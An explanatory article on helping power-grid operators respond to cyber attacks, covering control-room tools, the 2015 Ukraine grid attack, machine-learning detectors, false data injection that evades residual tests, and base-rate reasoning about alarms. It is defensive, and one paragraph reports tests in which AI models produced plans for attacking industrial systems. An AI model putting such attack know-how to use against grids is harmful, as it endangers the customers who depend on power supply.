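# Decision support for power-grid operators under cyber attack: from machine-learning detection to human decisions

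## The control room and what a cyber attack does to it

Operators, called dispatchers at some companies, watch the electric power grid around the clock from control rooms far from the lines and substations they run. They get almost all their information about the grid through computers, and they control it mostly through the same computers. A cyber attack can therefore hide the state of the grid from operators, show them false data, or use their own controls to cut off customers. Power companies use machine learning to detect such attacks, but someone in the control room still has to decide how to respond to an alarm, often within minutes and with data that may be false.

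### The operator's work and tools

The transmission grid carries power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution networks deliver it to customers. Both have control rooms. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that people still carry out most control actions in North American transmission control rooms, discussing them with field crews and other control centres. Operators in the United States generally started out on line or substation crews, or ran reactors and shipboard power plants for the military.

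Some routine work is now automated. One program continually adjusts the output of power stations, and many lines reconnect by themselves after a fault. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, list the work left to operators in most centres: planned switching, studying what will happen when equipment comes out of service, and handling the outages and emergencies that automation can't clear.

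Remote operation depends on supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). In each substation a small computer, the remote terminal unit, reads the instruments and sends the values to the control room. The control room sends commands back, for instance to open a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that disconnects a line. Even a modest control area produces thousands of measurements every few seconds, too many for anyone to read, so the software raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit or a breaker changes position. According to Marot and colleagues, upgrades of protection and control equipment have typically sent far more alarms to the control room, and operators are now overwhelmed by information they don't need.

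An energy management system (EMS) is SCADA plus a set of analysis programs. One of these programs does state estimation. Measurements are imperfect and some are missing, so it combines them with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every junction. *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) says the purpose is to give the operator and the other programs one consistent picture to work from. The report is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the reliability standards for the continent's grid.

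Contingency analysis uses that picture to work out what would happen if each important piece of equipment were lost, one at a time. It is based on a rule that engineers call N-1, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes in *August 14th Blackout*: operators must run the system so that it stays reliable even if a key generator or line fails. For a large region such as western North America, a single run can cover more than 9,000 cases. NERC's standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most companies make one every five.

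Anderson and colleagues give an example from a training model. Three lines run between Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 are each near 70% of their thermal limit. An experienced operator can see without any software that if line 1 trips, line 2 must carry both loads, about 140% of its limit. Line 2 will then trip too, which could start a cascade of failures. The contingency program calculates an overload of 34.8% rather than 40%, presumably because some of the power flows along another route. Either way, the operator has to act before line 1 trips. Operators first try measures that cost nothing, such as switching capacitors or lines. Next they change how much each power station produces, and in an emergency they cut off customers. Where a violation could bring down a whole region, they usually have 15 minutes to act.

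Contingency analysis needs a good state estimate, which in turn needs good measurements, so a bad measurement can make both wrong. Operators know this and routinely doubt what their screens show. If a line shows zero flow, they check whether its breaker is actually open. They also check whether the power going into a substation equals the power coming out. Sometimes the contingency program fails to find a solution. The cause may be an error in the model or a developing voltage collapse, and the operator will usually phone an engineer to find out which.

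All this equipment is meant to give operators what researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided it into three levels, which Anderson and colleagues apply to grid operators. Perception is noticing individual facts, such as that line 3 is out and the bars for lines 1 and 2 have grown thick. Comprehension is understanding that, together, these facts mean two lines are carrying the load of three. Projection is foreseeing the 140%. An attack can impair awareness at any level. An operator may see every breaker open and still not realize that an intruder is opening them. In *Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Situational Awareness of Complex Operational Technology Attacks*, Nafees, Saxena and colleagues (2023) also count distinguishing normal operating disturbances from those caused by an attacker as part of the operator's task.

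### Who holds the evidence

Operators have only part of the evidence they would need for that. They know how the grid is behaving and how it should behave. The engineers who look after the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, can see whether a device has received an odd command or new internal software. Security analysts, who usually work in a separate security operations centre, can see suspicious logins and traffic on the company's computer networks.

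Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the December 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, shows how badly the signs of a single attack can be split among different staff. For each step of the attack, the report lists the staff who might have noticed it. Only IT and IT security staff could have spotted the network-scanning tool that the intruders disguised as an ordinary Windows file. Only engineers and OT staff (the laboratory's category that includes the control room) could have seen the breakers change position. When the intruders took over workstations by remote access, people in the control room saw the cursor move, while the sign available to IT staff was unusual remote-desktop traffic.

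The same analysts counted 48 kinds of trace from before the first sign of trouble in the control room, spread over as many as 575 days. They rated 34 of them highly perceivable, which is generous because they knew what they were looking for. No single group would have seen all 48 in its ordinary work. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, includes a simple remedy: security staff should ask operators whether anything odd has happened lately. Intruders who are still learning a control system may send it test commands, and the operator may be the only person who notices.

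### Four effects of an attack

Four effects of a cyber attack are worth distinguishing because the operator sees and has to do something different in each case. A real attack may well combine them.

In a loss of view, measurements stop arriving. The screen may go blank, fill with time-out messages or, worse, keep showing the last good values. This can happen without an attack, as it did on 14 August 2003, when the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. Its operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) they took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the software. During that time they didn't know that three high-voltage lines had gone out after touching trees, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The blackout that followed affected 50 million people.

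Most losses of view do far less harm. Companies reported 220 failures of EMS functions to NERC for 2018 to 2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none cut off power to any customer. Operators who can't see the grid can still telephone. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of grid companies, asked its industry which capabilities matter most when SCADA and the EMS are lost. In the ranking, voice links to the outside came first and voice links within the company second. Sending staff out to act as a "human remote terminal unit" came seventh, one place ahead of state estimation and contingency analysis.

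Loss of control means that the operator's commands no longer reach the equipment, or that the operator can no longer give any. For example, a breaker may not close when commanded, or the keyboard may stop responding. The screen may still show the state of the grid accurately. When the grid is running normally, loss of control need not cause an outage, because power keeps flowing through the lines that are already connected. The operator's remaining option is to send crews to work the switches by hand, which is slow because they have to drive to each site.

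When an attacker falsifies measurements, the operator's screen still appears to be working normally. The attacker may have altered readings of voltage or power flow, or replayed old ones. Nafees and colleagues class these as attacks on data integrity, of which false data injection is the best known. The controls still work, so an operator who responds correctly to the false readings may cut off customers to relieve an overload that exists only on the screen, or do nothing while a real line overheats. The remaining defence is to cross-check the readings. Checking that power in equals power out will expose a clumsy forgery, but to detect a consistent one the operator needs a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a neighbouring company's readings or a colleague standing in front of the meter.

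Malicious switching is the most direct of the four. The attacker sends genuine commands to open breakers, and customers lose power. If the view is intact, the operator sees the breakers open and the alarms come in, which can look a lot like a fault at first. If the controls still work, the operator can close the breakers, but the attacker can open them again. The lasting remedy is to cut the attacker's connection, which may also mean switching off the operator's own remote control.

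### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

Three of these effects occurred together in the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause a power cut. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews. A US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. Investigators from SANS did see some of that evidence. In July 2021, an update to the alert's public version attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

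The victims were three regional distribution companies. Intruders had probably got in through emailed documents many months before. They stole passwords and used them to log in to the control networks as staff. They also planned to hinder repairs. At one company, half an hour before they operated any breakers, they scheduled a power shutdown of the main data centre for several hours later.

At about 15:30, operators at Chernivtsioblenergo saw the cursors on their screens begin to move on their own and open breakers. Their own mice and keyboards had no effect, so they could only watch, and staff filmed it. The attack reached Kyivoblenergo around 15:35. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders there used their own control software to send commands directly to the company's server. Operators there may have seen breakers open without a moving cursor to alert them, although *Inside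 the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers at all three companies watching cursors move. The attack reached Prykarpattyaoblenergo at 16:06. At 16:10, staff at one company tried to stop the intruders by disabling the administrator account they were using, but the intruders switched to another account and continued.

The switching took about an hour and left roughly 225,000 customers without power. The number of substations affected is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC gave at least 27 across all three companies and suspected the true number was higher. It must have been, because they also report 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. ICS-CERT put the total at over 50, and Idaho National Laboratory put it at 57 or more.

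An operator's instinct at this point is to close the breakers again, but the intruders had acted to prevent this. They had changed passwords on key systems, and they overwrote the internal software of the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment. At least 16 substations could not receive remote commands from anyone until someone physically replaced the converters. The intruders also wiped computers with a program called KillDisk.

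The attack also disrupted the telephones, which operators rank first when SCADA is gone. At one company it cut off internal calls to regional offices and substations, and a flood of automated calls jammed a call centre. Idaho National Laboratory considers that the flood harmed situation awareness, because without SCADA the company relied on customers to learn where the power was out. SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers. Either motive has much the same effect on an operator who can't get the calls. Sobczak and Behr report that at 18:00 one control centre also lost its backup power, and staff who had been able to watch what was happening could no longer see anything.

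The companies responded by taking SCADA offline and sending engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. Power was back after about six hours, and after three at Kyivoblenergo. More than two months later, the companies were still running their substations manually. They had no prepared plan, and ICS-CERT credited the quick recovery to their experience of operating by hand. It also warned that American companies have more need of a plan because they rely more on automation.

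SANS and E-ISAC judged that the intruders caused the outage by taking control and switching, and that the loss of view only slowed the repairs. False measurements seem to have played no part, since none of the 21 techniques that Idaho National Laboratory identified involves them. What the operators saw was accurate, and where the cursor moved by itself they had little need of a machine-learning model to recognise an attack, but by then they could do almost nothing about it. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, from evidence that lay mostly outside the control room. In one case the intruders created new accounts, and ICS-CERT believes that monitoring would have alerted administrators weeks ahead.

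Those intruders needed months to study three different control systems, and AI can now do some of that work. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) reports tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten unnamed AI models produced successful plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. The best freely downloadable model did so in 36%. Frenos tested plans, not actual break-ins, but its set-up was fairly simple and it expects that better tools would have raised the scores.

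## What a machine-learning detector reports

A machine-learning detector is a program that learns from recorded data to tell attacks from normal operation. Some detectors learn from examples that people have labelled as attack or normal. Others learn only what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data differ. The output may be only a red light on a screen, or it may include a score, the type of attack, the equipment affected or the reasons for the alarm. Some detectors can also report that a case is too uncertain to classify. Each kind of output has a different use, but an operator can misread any of them, and all are limited by the data the detector receives.

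### What the detector can read

When a substation reports that a line is carrying 100 MW, the message has a header, which gives the sender, the receiver and the kind of message, and contents, here the number 100. That number is also a physical measurement, and because power flows obey physical laws, it should fit the readings at the other end of the line and at nearby substations. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, treat headers, contents and physical measurements as three layers, and argue that a detector can only find what is present in the layer it reads.

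From message headers, a detector can learn which devices normally exchange messages, how often and of what kind, but it can't see the values the messages carry. If it also reads the contents, it can flag an impossible voltage or an unusual command, but it can't tell a plausible false reading from a real one. With physical measurements, it can check whether the values are consistent with each other, but it will miss an intruder who hasn't changed any of them yet.

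Hoque and colleagues tested how well a detector could find attacks from message headers alone, using recorded traffic in IEC 104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. They divided the recordings into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. The detector flagged 98% of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those in which an attacker replayed old messages, since both disturb the pattern of traffic. It flagged only 11% of the windows in which an attacker changed the reported values. Adding statistics on how rare or varied the message types were barely helped, because the attacks used only message types that also occur in normal traffic. A better algorithm would have had the same problem, since the header doesn't contain the altered value.

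They then simulated the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network with 14 buses, which are junctions where lines, power stations or customers connect. This time they trained the detector on traffic data alone, on how well the physical measurements fitted together alone, and on both. The table gives the share of attacks it flagged in each case.

| Data the detector reads | Disrupted traffic | False values that don't fit together | False values that fit together |
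|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic only | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Physical fit only | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The researchers set the detector to raise false alarms in about 5% of attack-free cases, so a detection rate of 6% or 7% means it flagged those attacks hardly more often than it flagged cases with no attack.

Some evidence lies outside all three layers. In *Sherlock*, a set of simulated grid recordings for testing detectors, Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) point out that software on a device may find altered firmware before the attacker has sent anything. Network monitoring may reveal a newly attached device. Only a check on the physical process will expose a remote terminal unit that confirms commands but doesn't carry them out. They recommend combining all of these methods. Until a company combines them, the operator needs to know which layers a detector reads, because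 if it raises no alarm, that is evidence only about those layers.

### State estimation and the residual test

Control rooms had a check for bad measurements long before machine learning. It is part of state estimation, and in its simplified form it starts from this equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, and x, the state, is the list of unknown quantities that determine the condition of the grid. In the simplified form, these are the voltage angles at each bus, and the differences between them determine how much power flows along each line. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that engineers derive from the network model. Multiplying H by x gives what every meter should read if the grid is in state x. The measurement error, e, is the small random inaccuracy of the meters.

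There are normally more measurements than unknowns, so no state fits all of them exactly. The program picks the estimate, written x̂, that makes the weighted sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds a weight for each meter, larger for the more accurate ones (one divided by the variance of the meter's error). The raised T means that the rows and columns of the matrix change places, and the raised −1 means the inverse of the matrix. What the estimate fails to explain is the list of residuals:

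r = z − Hx̂

The program raises an alarm if ‖r‖ > η. ‖r‖ is the overall size of the residuals, the square root of the sum of their squares. The threshold η depends on how much error is normal for the meters.

In a simple example, a line carries 100 MW and has two meters with equal weight. The state is a single number, the flow, and the estimate is the average of the two readings. If one meter reads 100 and the other 130, the estimate is 115. The residuals are −15 and +15, and their overall size is about 21 MW. If the meters are normally accurate to a megawatt or two, the test raises an alarm. The estimate of 115 is also wrong, and the test can't show which meter is at fault because both residuals are the same size.

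If both meters read 130 MW, the estimate is 130 MW, both residuals are zero because the meters agree, and the test raises no alarm. The operator would get the same readings if the line really carried 130 MW, so no test that uses only these two numbers can distinguish the two situations, with or without machine learning.

Real control rooms use a fuller, nonlinear version of the model, which has the same weakness. In a simulation by Hoque and colleagues, false but consistent measurements moved one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees, but the test statistic averaged 43.6 with or without the attack.

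Machine learning can add a further check by comparing new estimates with the grid's past behavior. Demand at different places tends to rise and fall together, so a grid in normal operation uses only a small part of the physically possible combinations of voltage and angle. The researchers trained a detector on normal estimates and had it flag any that lay outside that region. On the 14-bus system, it caught every attack that introduced false values gradually, while the residual test can catch none of these. It caught only half of the attacks that shifted a voltage angle by a tenth of a degree in one step. On a 118-bus system, it caught every gradual attack except at the slowest rate tested, where it caught 48%. The demand patterns were synthetic, and real ones may be less regular.

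### Alarms and scores

An operator uses a yes/no alarm to decide whether to stop and check something. The detector nearly always produces this alarm by comparing a score with a threshold.

Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, built detectors for 33 power plants on models of the Swiss, Spanish and German transmission grids. Two of their nine algorithms learned to predict a plant's output from its own output over the previous hours and the current output of the other plants. They score each reading by the gap between the predicted and reported output. This comparison matters most for hydroelectric plants, which start and stop so often that a reading of zero is normal. A zero is suspicious only when the plant should be running, judging by the rest of the grid. The researchers call this a contextual anomaly.

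The predictions were typically off by 6–7% of a plant's full capacity, though the error ranged from 2% to 16% across plants. Including the plant's output from one hour earlier cut the average error on the Swiss grid from around 20% to under 10%. Adding the consumption at every bus did not improve the predictions, perhaps because it obscured the useful data. The researchers chose thresholds to catch false readings of at least 50 MW, so an operator can't assume that a reading is accurate to within 10 MW because there is no alarm. A practical advantage of these detectors is that they produce an expected value, so they can show an operator "Reported 0 MW, expected about 150", which is more useful than a red light.

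Whoever sets a detector's threshold is trading missed attacks against false alarms. Among the algorithms that learned from labelled examples, one neural network missed fewer than 5% of the false readings, but up to 12% of its alarms were false. Two others kept false alarms below 5% of all their alarms but missed more attacks. Gillioz and colleagues ranked the algorithms with a measure that penalizes a missed attack more than a false alarm. That choice reflects a judgement about what operators need, and operators who already receive too many alarms might disagree.

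Many tests ignore when an alarm starts and ends. Wagner and colleagues ran five published detectors on 12 hours of simulated traffic from a small distribution grid with 18 attacks. The most sensitive detector started an alarm during 16 of the attacks, after 81 seconds on average, and raised 33 false alarms. Another detected 7 attacks and raised 10 false alarms. Two each produced a single alarm that lasted for most of the test. Such an alarm coincides with many attacks when scored second by second, but an operator can't tell from it when an attack began. The researchers therefore counted an attack as detected only if an alarm started during it. Even these results came after they had removed the measurements most affected by maintenance and switching, which a real control room couldn't do.

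If the detector reports the score as well as the alarm, the operator can see how far over the threshold a case is and which of several alarms to look at first. But many scores run from 0 to 1, so they can be mistaken for probabilities. The main detector that Hoque and colleagues used is a random forest, made up of 300 decision trees that each vote for a label. If 270 trees vote for "attack", the score is 0.90, which is the share of trees that agreed rather than the probability that the grid is under attack.

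Neural networks have the same problem for a different reason. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, trained a detector on data in which half of the examples contain an attack. For the 118-bus system, the training also weighted errors on attacked buses nearly seven times as heavily as errors on clean ones. Both choices help the network learn what attacks look like, but they also push its scores above the true probabilities in a control room, where attacks are rare. Finding the probability that an alarm is real, given that rarity, requires a separate calculation.

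### Attack type and location

A detector names the type of attack by computing a score for each of its labels and reporting the label with the highest score. One of the data sets that Hoque and colleagues used has six labels: normal operation, false data injection, ransomware, password guessing, a backdoor, and a reverse shell, which is a connection that lets an intruder run commands on a machine from outside. The label helps the operator decide what to do next. For false data injection, the operator needs to check the readings against another source, and for ransomware, to call the security analysts and prepare for the screens to stop working.

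The detector's label is the best match from a fixed list. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Deep Learning Model for Intrusion Detection in Smart Grid* (2025) uses a collection of IEC 104 traffic with twelve kinds of attack. A detector trained on those twelve will label a thirteenth as one of them or as normal. Some errors also matter more than others. The random forest sometimes confused ransomware with reverse shells, which matters less because an operator would call the security analysts for either. It also labelled five normal windows as backdoors, which would have sent the analysts looking for an intruder when there was none.

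Detectors that learn only from normal data can't identify the type of anomaly they find. Gillioz and colleagues note that an odd reading from a power plant may come from a broken sensor, an attack, or a plant that really has disconnected. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which deals with nuclear reactor signals, warns that an anomaly alone doesn't confirm that someone has injected false data or show where it came from.

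If a detector locates the false data at a few buses, the operator can set aside those readings, send someone to inspect the buses, and keep working with the rest of the data. Without a location, the whole network becomes unreliable as a basis for corrective action, according to *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (Abdulin and Narimani, 2026).

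Most recent work on locating attacks uses graph neural networks, which combine the data from each bus with data from neighbouring buses in the grid. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes one such detector that outperformed earlier ones on test systems of up to 300 buses. The later of Abdulin and Narimani's two detectors gives every bus a score, flags those above 0.5, and raises the alarm for the whole grid if it flags any bus. Getting the alarm right is therefore much easier than getting the location right, because one correct flag is enough for the alarm, while the location requires the right answer for all 118 buses.

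The results reflect this. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms in one figure:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. On the 118-bus system, the detector scored 93.91% for detecting attacks and 84.97% for locating them. On the 300-bus system, it scored 91.94% and 83.73%. It beat the five other models in the comparison, including its predecessor, on all four figures.

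An F1 score does not show whether a detector's mistakes are mostly missed attacks or false alarms. The 118-bus test had 2,880 snapshots of the grid under attack and 2,880 without. The detector caught 88.61% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 0.10% of the clean snapshots, so it missed about 328 attacks and raised about three false alarms. An operator would have good reason to take its alarms seriously, at least on data like these, but much less reason to assume the grid is safe when there is no alarm.

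The location figure probably overstates performance too. A clean snapshot scores 100% if the detector flags no bus, and half of the snapshots were clean. If the average of 84.97% includes them, as the scoring rule suggests, the average for snapshots under attack is about 70%. Scores for whole snapshots can also hide weaker results at individual buses. Abdulin and Narimani's earlier detector had a location score of at least 95% on 83% of snapshots from the 14-bus system, but only 49% of buses reached that level when the researchers scored each bus over the whole test. They attributed this to the many buses that were rarely attacked in the data. The per-bus figure is the relevant one for an operator wondering about a particular substation.

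Even a correct location shows only where the readings are false. The intruder may be elsewhere, for instance on the connection between the substation and the control room, as in some of the attacks in Sherlock. Wagner and colleagues want detectors to monitor several points in the network to help trace an attack's origin and spare crews a wasted journey.

### Explanations

An operator who gets an alarm will want to know why. Cobilean, Mavikumbure and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Visualization Methods for Cyber-Physical Security*, argue that a display should show the affected devices and explain the abnormal behaviour, so that the operator understands what happened and which actions to take. The usual tool for the explanation is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a detector's score among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it is a way to share out a team's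 winnings among the players. The contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is how many there are. S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and the sum (Σ) runs over all such groups. f(S) is the detector's score when it has only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in the score when input i joins the group. The fraction with the factorials weights each change so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

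Suppose a detector has two inputs, a voltage and a count of network packets. Its score is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the voltage alone, 0.50 with the packet count alone and 0.90 with both. The voltage raises the score by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, an average of 0.30. The packet count raises it by 0.40 or 0.60, an average of 0.50. The two averages add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The random forest has 34 inputs, which can be combined in about 17 billion ways, so software generally uses a shortcut or an estimate.

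Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids*, distinguish global explanations, which rank the inputs over a whole data set, from local ones, which concern a single event. An engineer checking a detector needs a global explanation, while an operator facing an alarm needs a local one. *ASTRO* (2026) gives an example of a local explanation from a confirmed attack on a water plant. The largest contributions came from the level sensors under attack and the pumps connected to them, which would direct staff to the right part of the plant.

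SHAP describes how the detector arrived at its score, so the input at the top of the list may not be the cause of the anomaly. A detector can arrive at the right score for a bad reason. In the global ranking by Hoque and colleagues, the top two inputs were the number of packets and their total length. They warn that both may reflect the conditions on the day of recording, because each type of attack was recorded in a separate session. The physical process can also obscure the cause. A false tank level may cause a controller to start a pump, and the pump's unusual behaviour may then stand out more than the false reading.

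Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested how often such lists identify the right device. They applied eight explanation methods, including SHAP, to five detectors and 156 manipulations of sensors and equipment, from two water systems and a simulated chemical plant. The methods did worse than earlier studies had suggested, one of which used only two attacks. Timing was a large part of the problem. The explanations worked best on data from the start of the manipulation, but the detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or long afterwards, and explanations computed at those moments were inaccurate. Small manipulations were especially hard to trace, and so were manipulations of equipment with only a few settings, such as a valve that is open or shut. Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone. The researchers see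 potential for explanations in work that doesn't have to happen in real time, but that is of little help to an operator who has 15 minutes to act.

None of those 156 cases came from a power grid. Fung and colleagues think that explanations of this kind may matter less in systems, such as grids, where engineers can model the physics well. But there is some evidence that the weakness carries over to grids. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that its own method identified the inputs relevant to attacks on several IEEE test grids more accurately than a SHAP ranking did. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) suggests that the weakness arises because SHAP and similar methods emphasize the importance of single inputs and neglect how sensors and equipment affect one another.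 A SHAP list is best used as a list of places for an operator to look. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether having one leads to better decisions.

### Abstention

A detector can also pass a case to a person instead of labeling it. In the random forest, the confidence of a decision is the share of trees that voted for the winning label. Confidence averaged 0.93 when the detector was right and 0.65 when it was wrong. Hoque and colleagues therefore had the detector abstain on the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence. Those cases contained 88% of its errors, and accuracy on the rest was 99.3%, compared with 95.6% on all cases.

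A person would have to handle the other 20% of windows. In the test, that would have been about 306 of 1,529, and the detector had classified roughly 247 of those correctly. Each window lasted half a second, so a person would receive a new case every two and a half seconds on average. A control room would have to group the cases or make the detector abstain much less often.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses a different method, conformal prediction. The detector produces a set of possible labels for each case. Its designers use labelled examples to adjust the size of the sets so that they include the correct label in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If the set contains one label, the detector reports it, and if it contains several or none, the case goes to a human analyst. The output can therefore be "ransomware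 or reverse shell", which is more useful to an operator than "uncertain" alone.

An operator who is short of time may treat an abstention as an all-clear. In the IEC 104 recordings, that would often have been wrong. Of the windows in which the header-based detector missed an attack carried out through message contents, 91–96% had a confidence below 0.7. A rule to abstain below that level would have sent nearly all of them to someone who could check the physical measurements. The rule fails when false data look entirely normal. If both meters on the line read 130 MW, a detector that has only those two readings has nothing to indicate that they are false.

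## How far an alarm should be believed

An alarm raises the probability that an attack is under way, but that probability may still be tiny. It depends on the detector's recall (the share of attacked cases that trigger an alarm), its false-alarm rate (the share of attack-free cases that trigger one) and the base rate (the share of all cases that are attacks). Attacks on power grids are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Operators can still use such alarms when responding takes little effort and causes little disruption, or when other evidence supports them. Published test scores seldom include the numbers a company needs to calculate the probability of an attack, and some of the scores are much too high.

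### From the false-alarm rate to a probability

Suppose a detector classifies one snapshot of the grid every minute, or 1,440 a day, with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that an attack happens on one day in 1,000 and lasts for ten snapshots.

In 1,000 days, the detector classifies 1,440,000 snapshots, ten of which show an attack. It raises an alarm for 9.5 of those ten on average. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the rest, about 72,000 in total or 72 a day, so only about one alarm in 7,600 is real.

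Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in general form:

P(attack | alarm) = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Here r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, in this case 1 in 144,000. The top line is the share of all snapshots that show an attack and set off the alarm. The bottom line adds the clean snapshots that set it off too. For quick reckoning it is easier to use odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before × r/f

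With these numbers r/f is 19. The alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, but they started at 1 to 143,999.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate (r/f) rises to 950. The operator then gets about 1.4 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 150 is real. Improving recall helps much less. If a detector caught every attack but still had a 5% false-alarm rate, only one alarm in 7,200 would be real. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the detector could raise only one false alarm every 105 days.

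Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a small office network with two intrusions a day, a far higher base rate than the one above. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real. He compares this to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill.

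A false-alarm rate also means little until you know how many judgements the detector makes. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that judges the grid every minute raises 1.4 false alarms a day, while one that judges it every half second raises 173. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) works out the extreme case of a large network whose detector judges every packet and is wrong about 0.37% of them, which produces more than 440,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

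When the detector raises no alarm, the probability of an attack in that snapshot falls from 1 in 144,000 to about 1 in 2.7 million. Nearly all of the operator's reason for calm is the rarity of attacks, which made one very unlikely even before the detector's result.

The base rate is the least certain of the three numbers. One attack day in 1,000 is an assumption, and if the true figure is one in 10,000, real alarms are ten times rarer. The base rate also changes with new information. Suppose the security analysts find an intruder in the company's network and put the chance of an attack on the grid today at one in ten. An alarm from the detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate now has a 40% chance of being real, although the detector hasn't changed. So an operator who doesn't know what the analysts found can't judge the alarm properly.

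### Persistence and second sources

One alarm is weak evidence, so it makes sense for the control room to wait for several in a row or require an alarm from a second detector. The table shows the effect of doing this if every detector has a recall of 95% and all errors are independent, meaning that one false alarm does not make another more likely.

| Rule for alerting the operator | False alarms in 1,000 days | True alarms in 1,000 days | Share that are real |
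|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | 72,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 7,600 |
| One alarm, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1,440 | 9.5 | 1 in 150 |
| Two detectors agree, 5% each | 3,600 | 9.0 | 1 in 400 |
| Three alarms in a row, 5% | 180 | 6.9 | 1 in 27 |
| Five alarms in a row, 5% | 0.45 | 4.6 | 91% |

Requiring five alarms in a row would provide strong evidence of an attack and still catch about 97% of the ten-minute attacks. It would also add a delay of at least four minutes, which is a long time if an attacker is opening breakers.

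Errors are rarely independent. Whatever causes an error at 10:00, such as a line out for maintenance or a drifting meter, is usually still there at 10:01. Hoque and colleagues note that neighbouring time windows in their data are strongly correlated. Suppose that after one false alarm the chance of another in the next minute is 90% rather than 5%. Three in a row then occur in about 4% of clean snapshots (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the operator gets 58 false alarms a day. Requiring three alarms in a row then delays the warning by two minutes without raising the share of alarms that are real.

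Agreement between two detectors can be equally weak evidence. If switching work disturbs both, so that the second raises a false alarm half the time when the first does, about one alarm in 4,000 is real instead of one in 400. Detectors that read the same meters probably share many of their errors. A colleague at the substation is a better second source, provided they read the meter itself and not a screen showing the same SCADA data.

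Two sources can also miss the same attack. In the simulation by Hoque and colleagues, even the detector that used both traffic and physical fit flagged consistent false values about as often as clean data, which makes r/f roughly 1. Whether that detector raises an alarm therefore barely changes the odds of this kind of attack.

### When to act

How probable an attack has to be before the operator should respond depends on what the response costs. Call the cost of responding when there is no attack C_false. Call the extra loss from not responding when there is one C_miss. If P is the probability of an attack, responding has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Responding is the cheaper choice when

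P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the cost of running a detector and the damage from attacks it misses. It warns that this calculation may require estimating how often unknown attacks occur.

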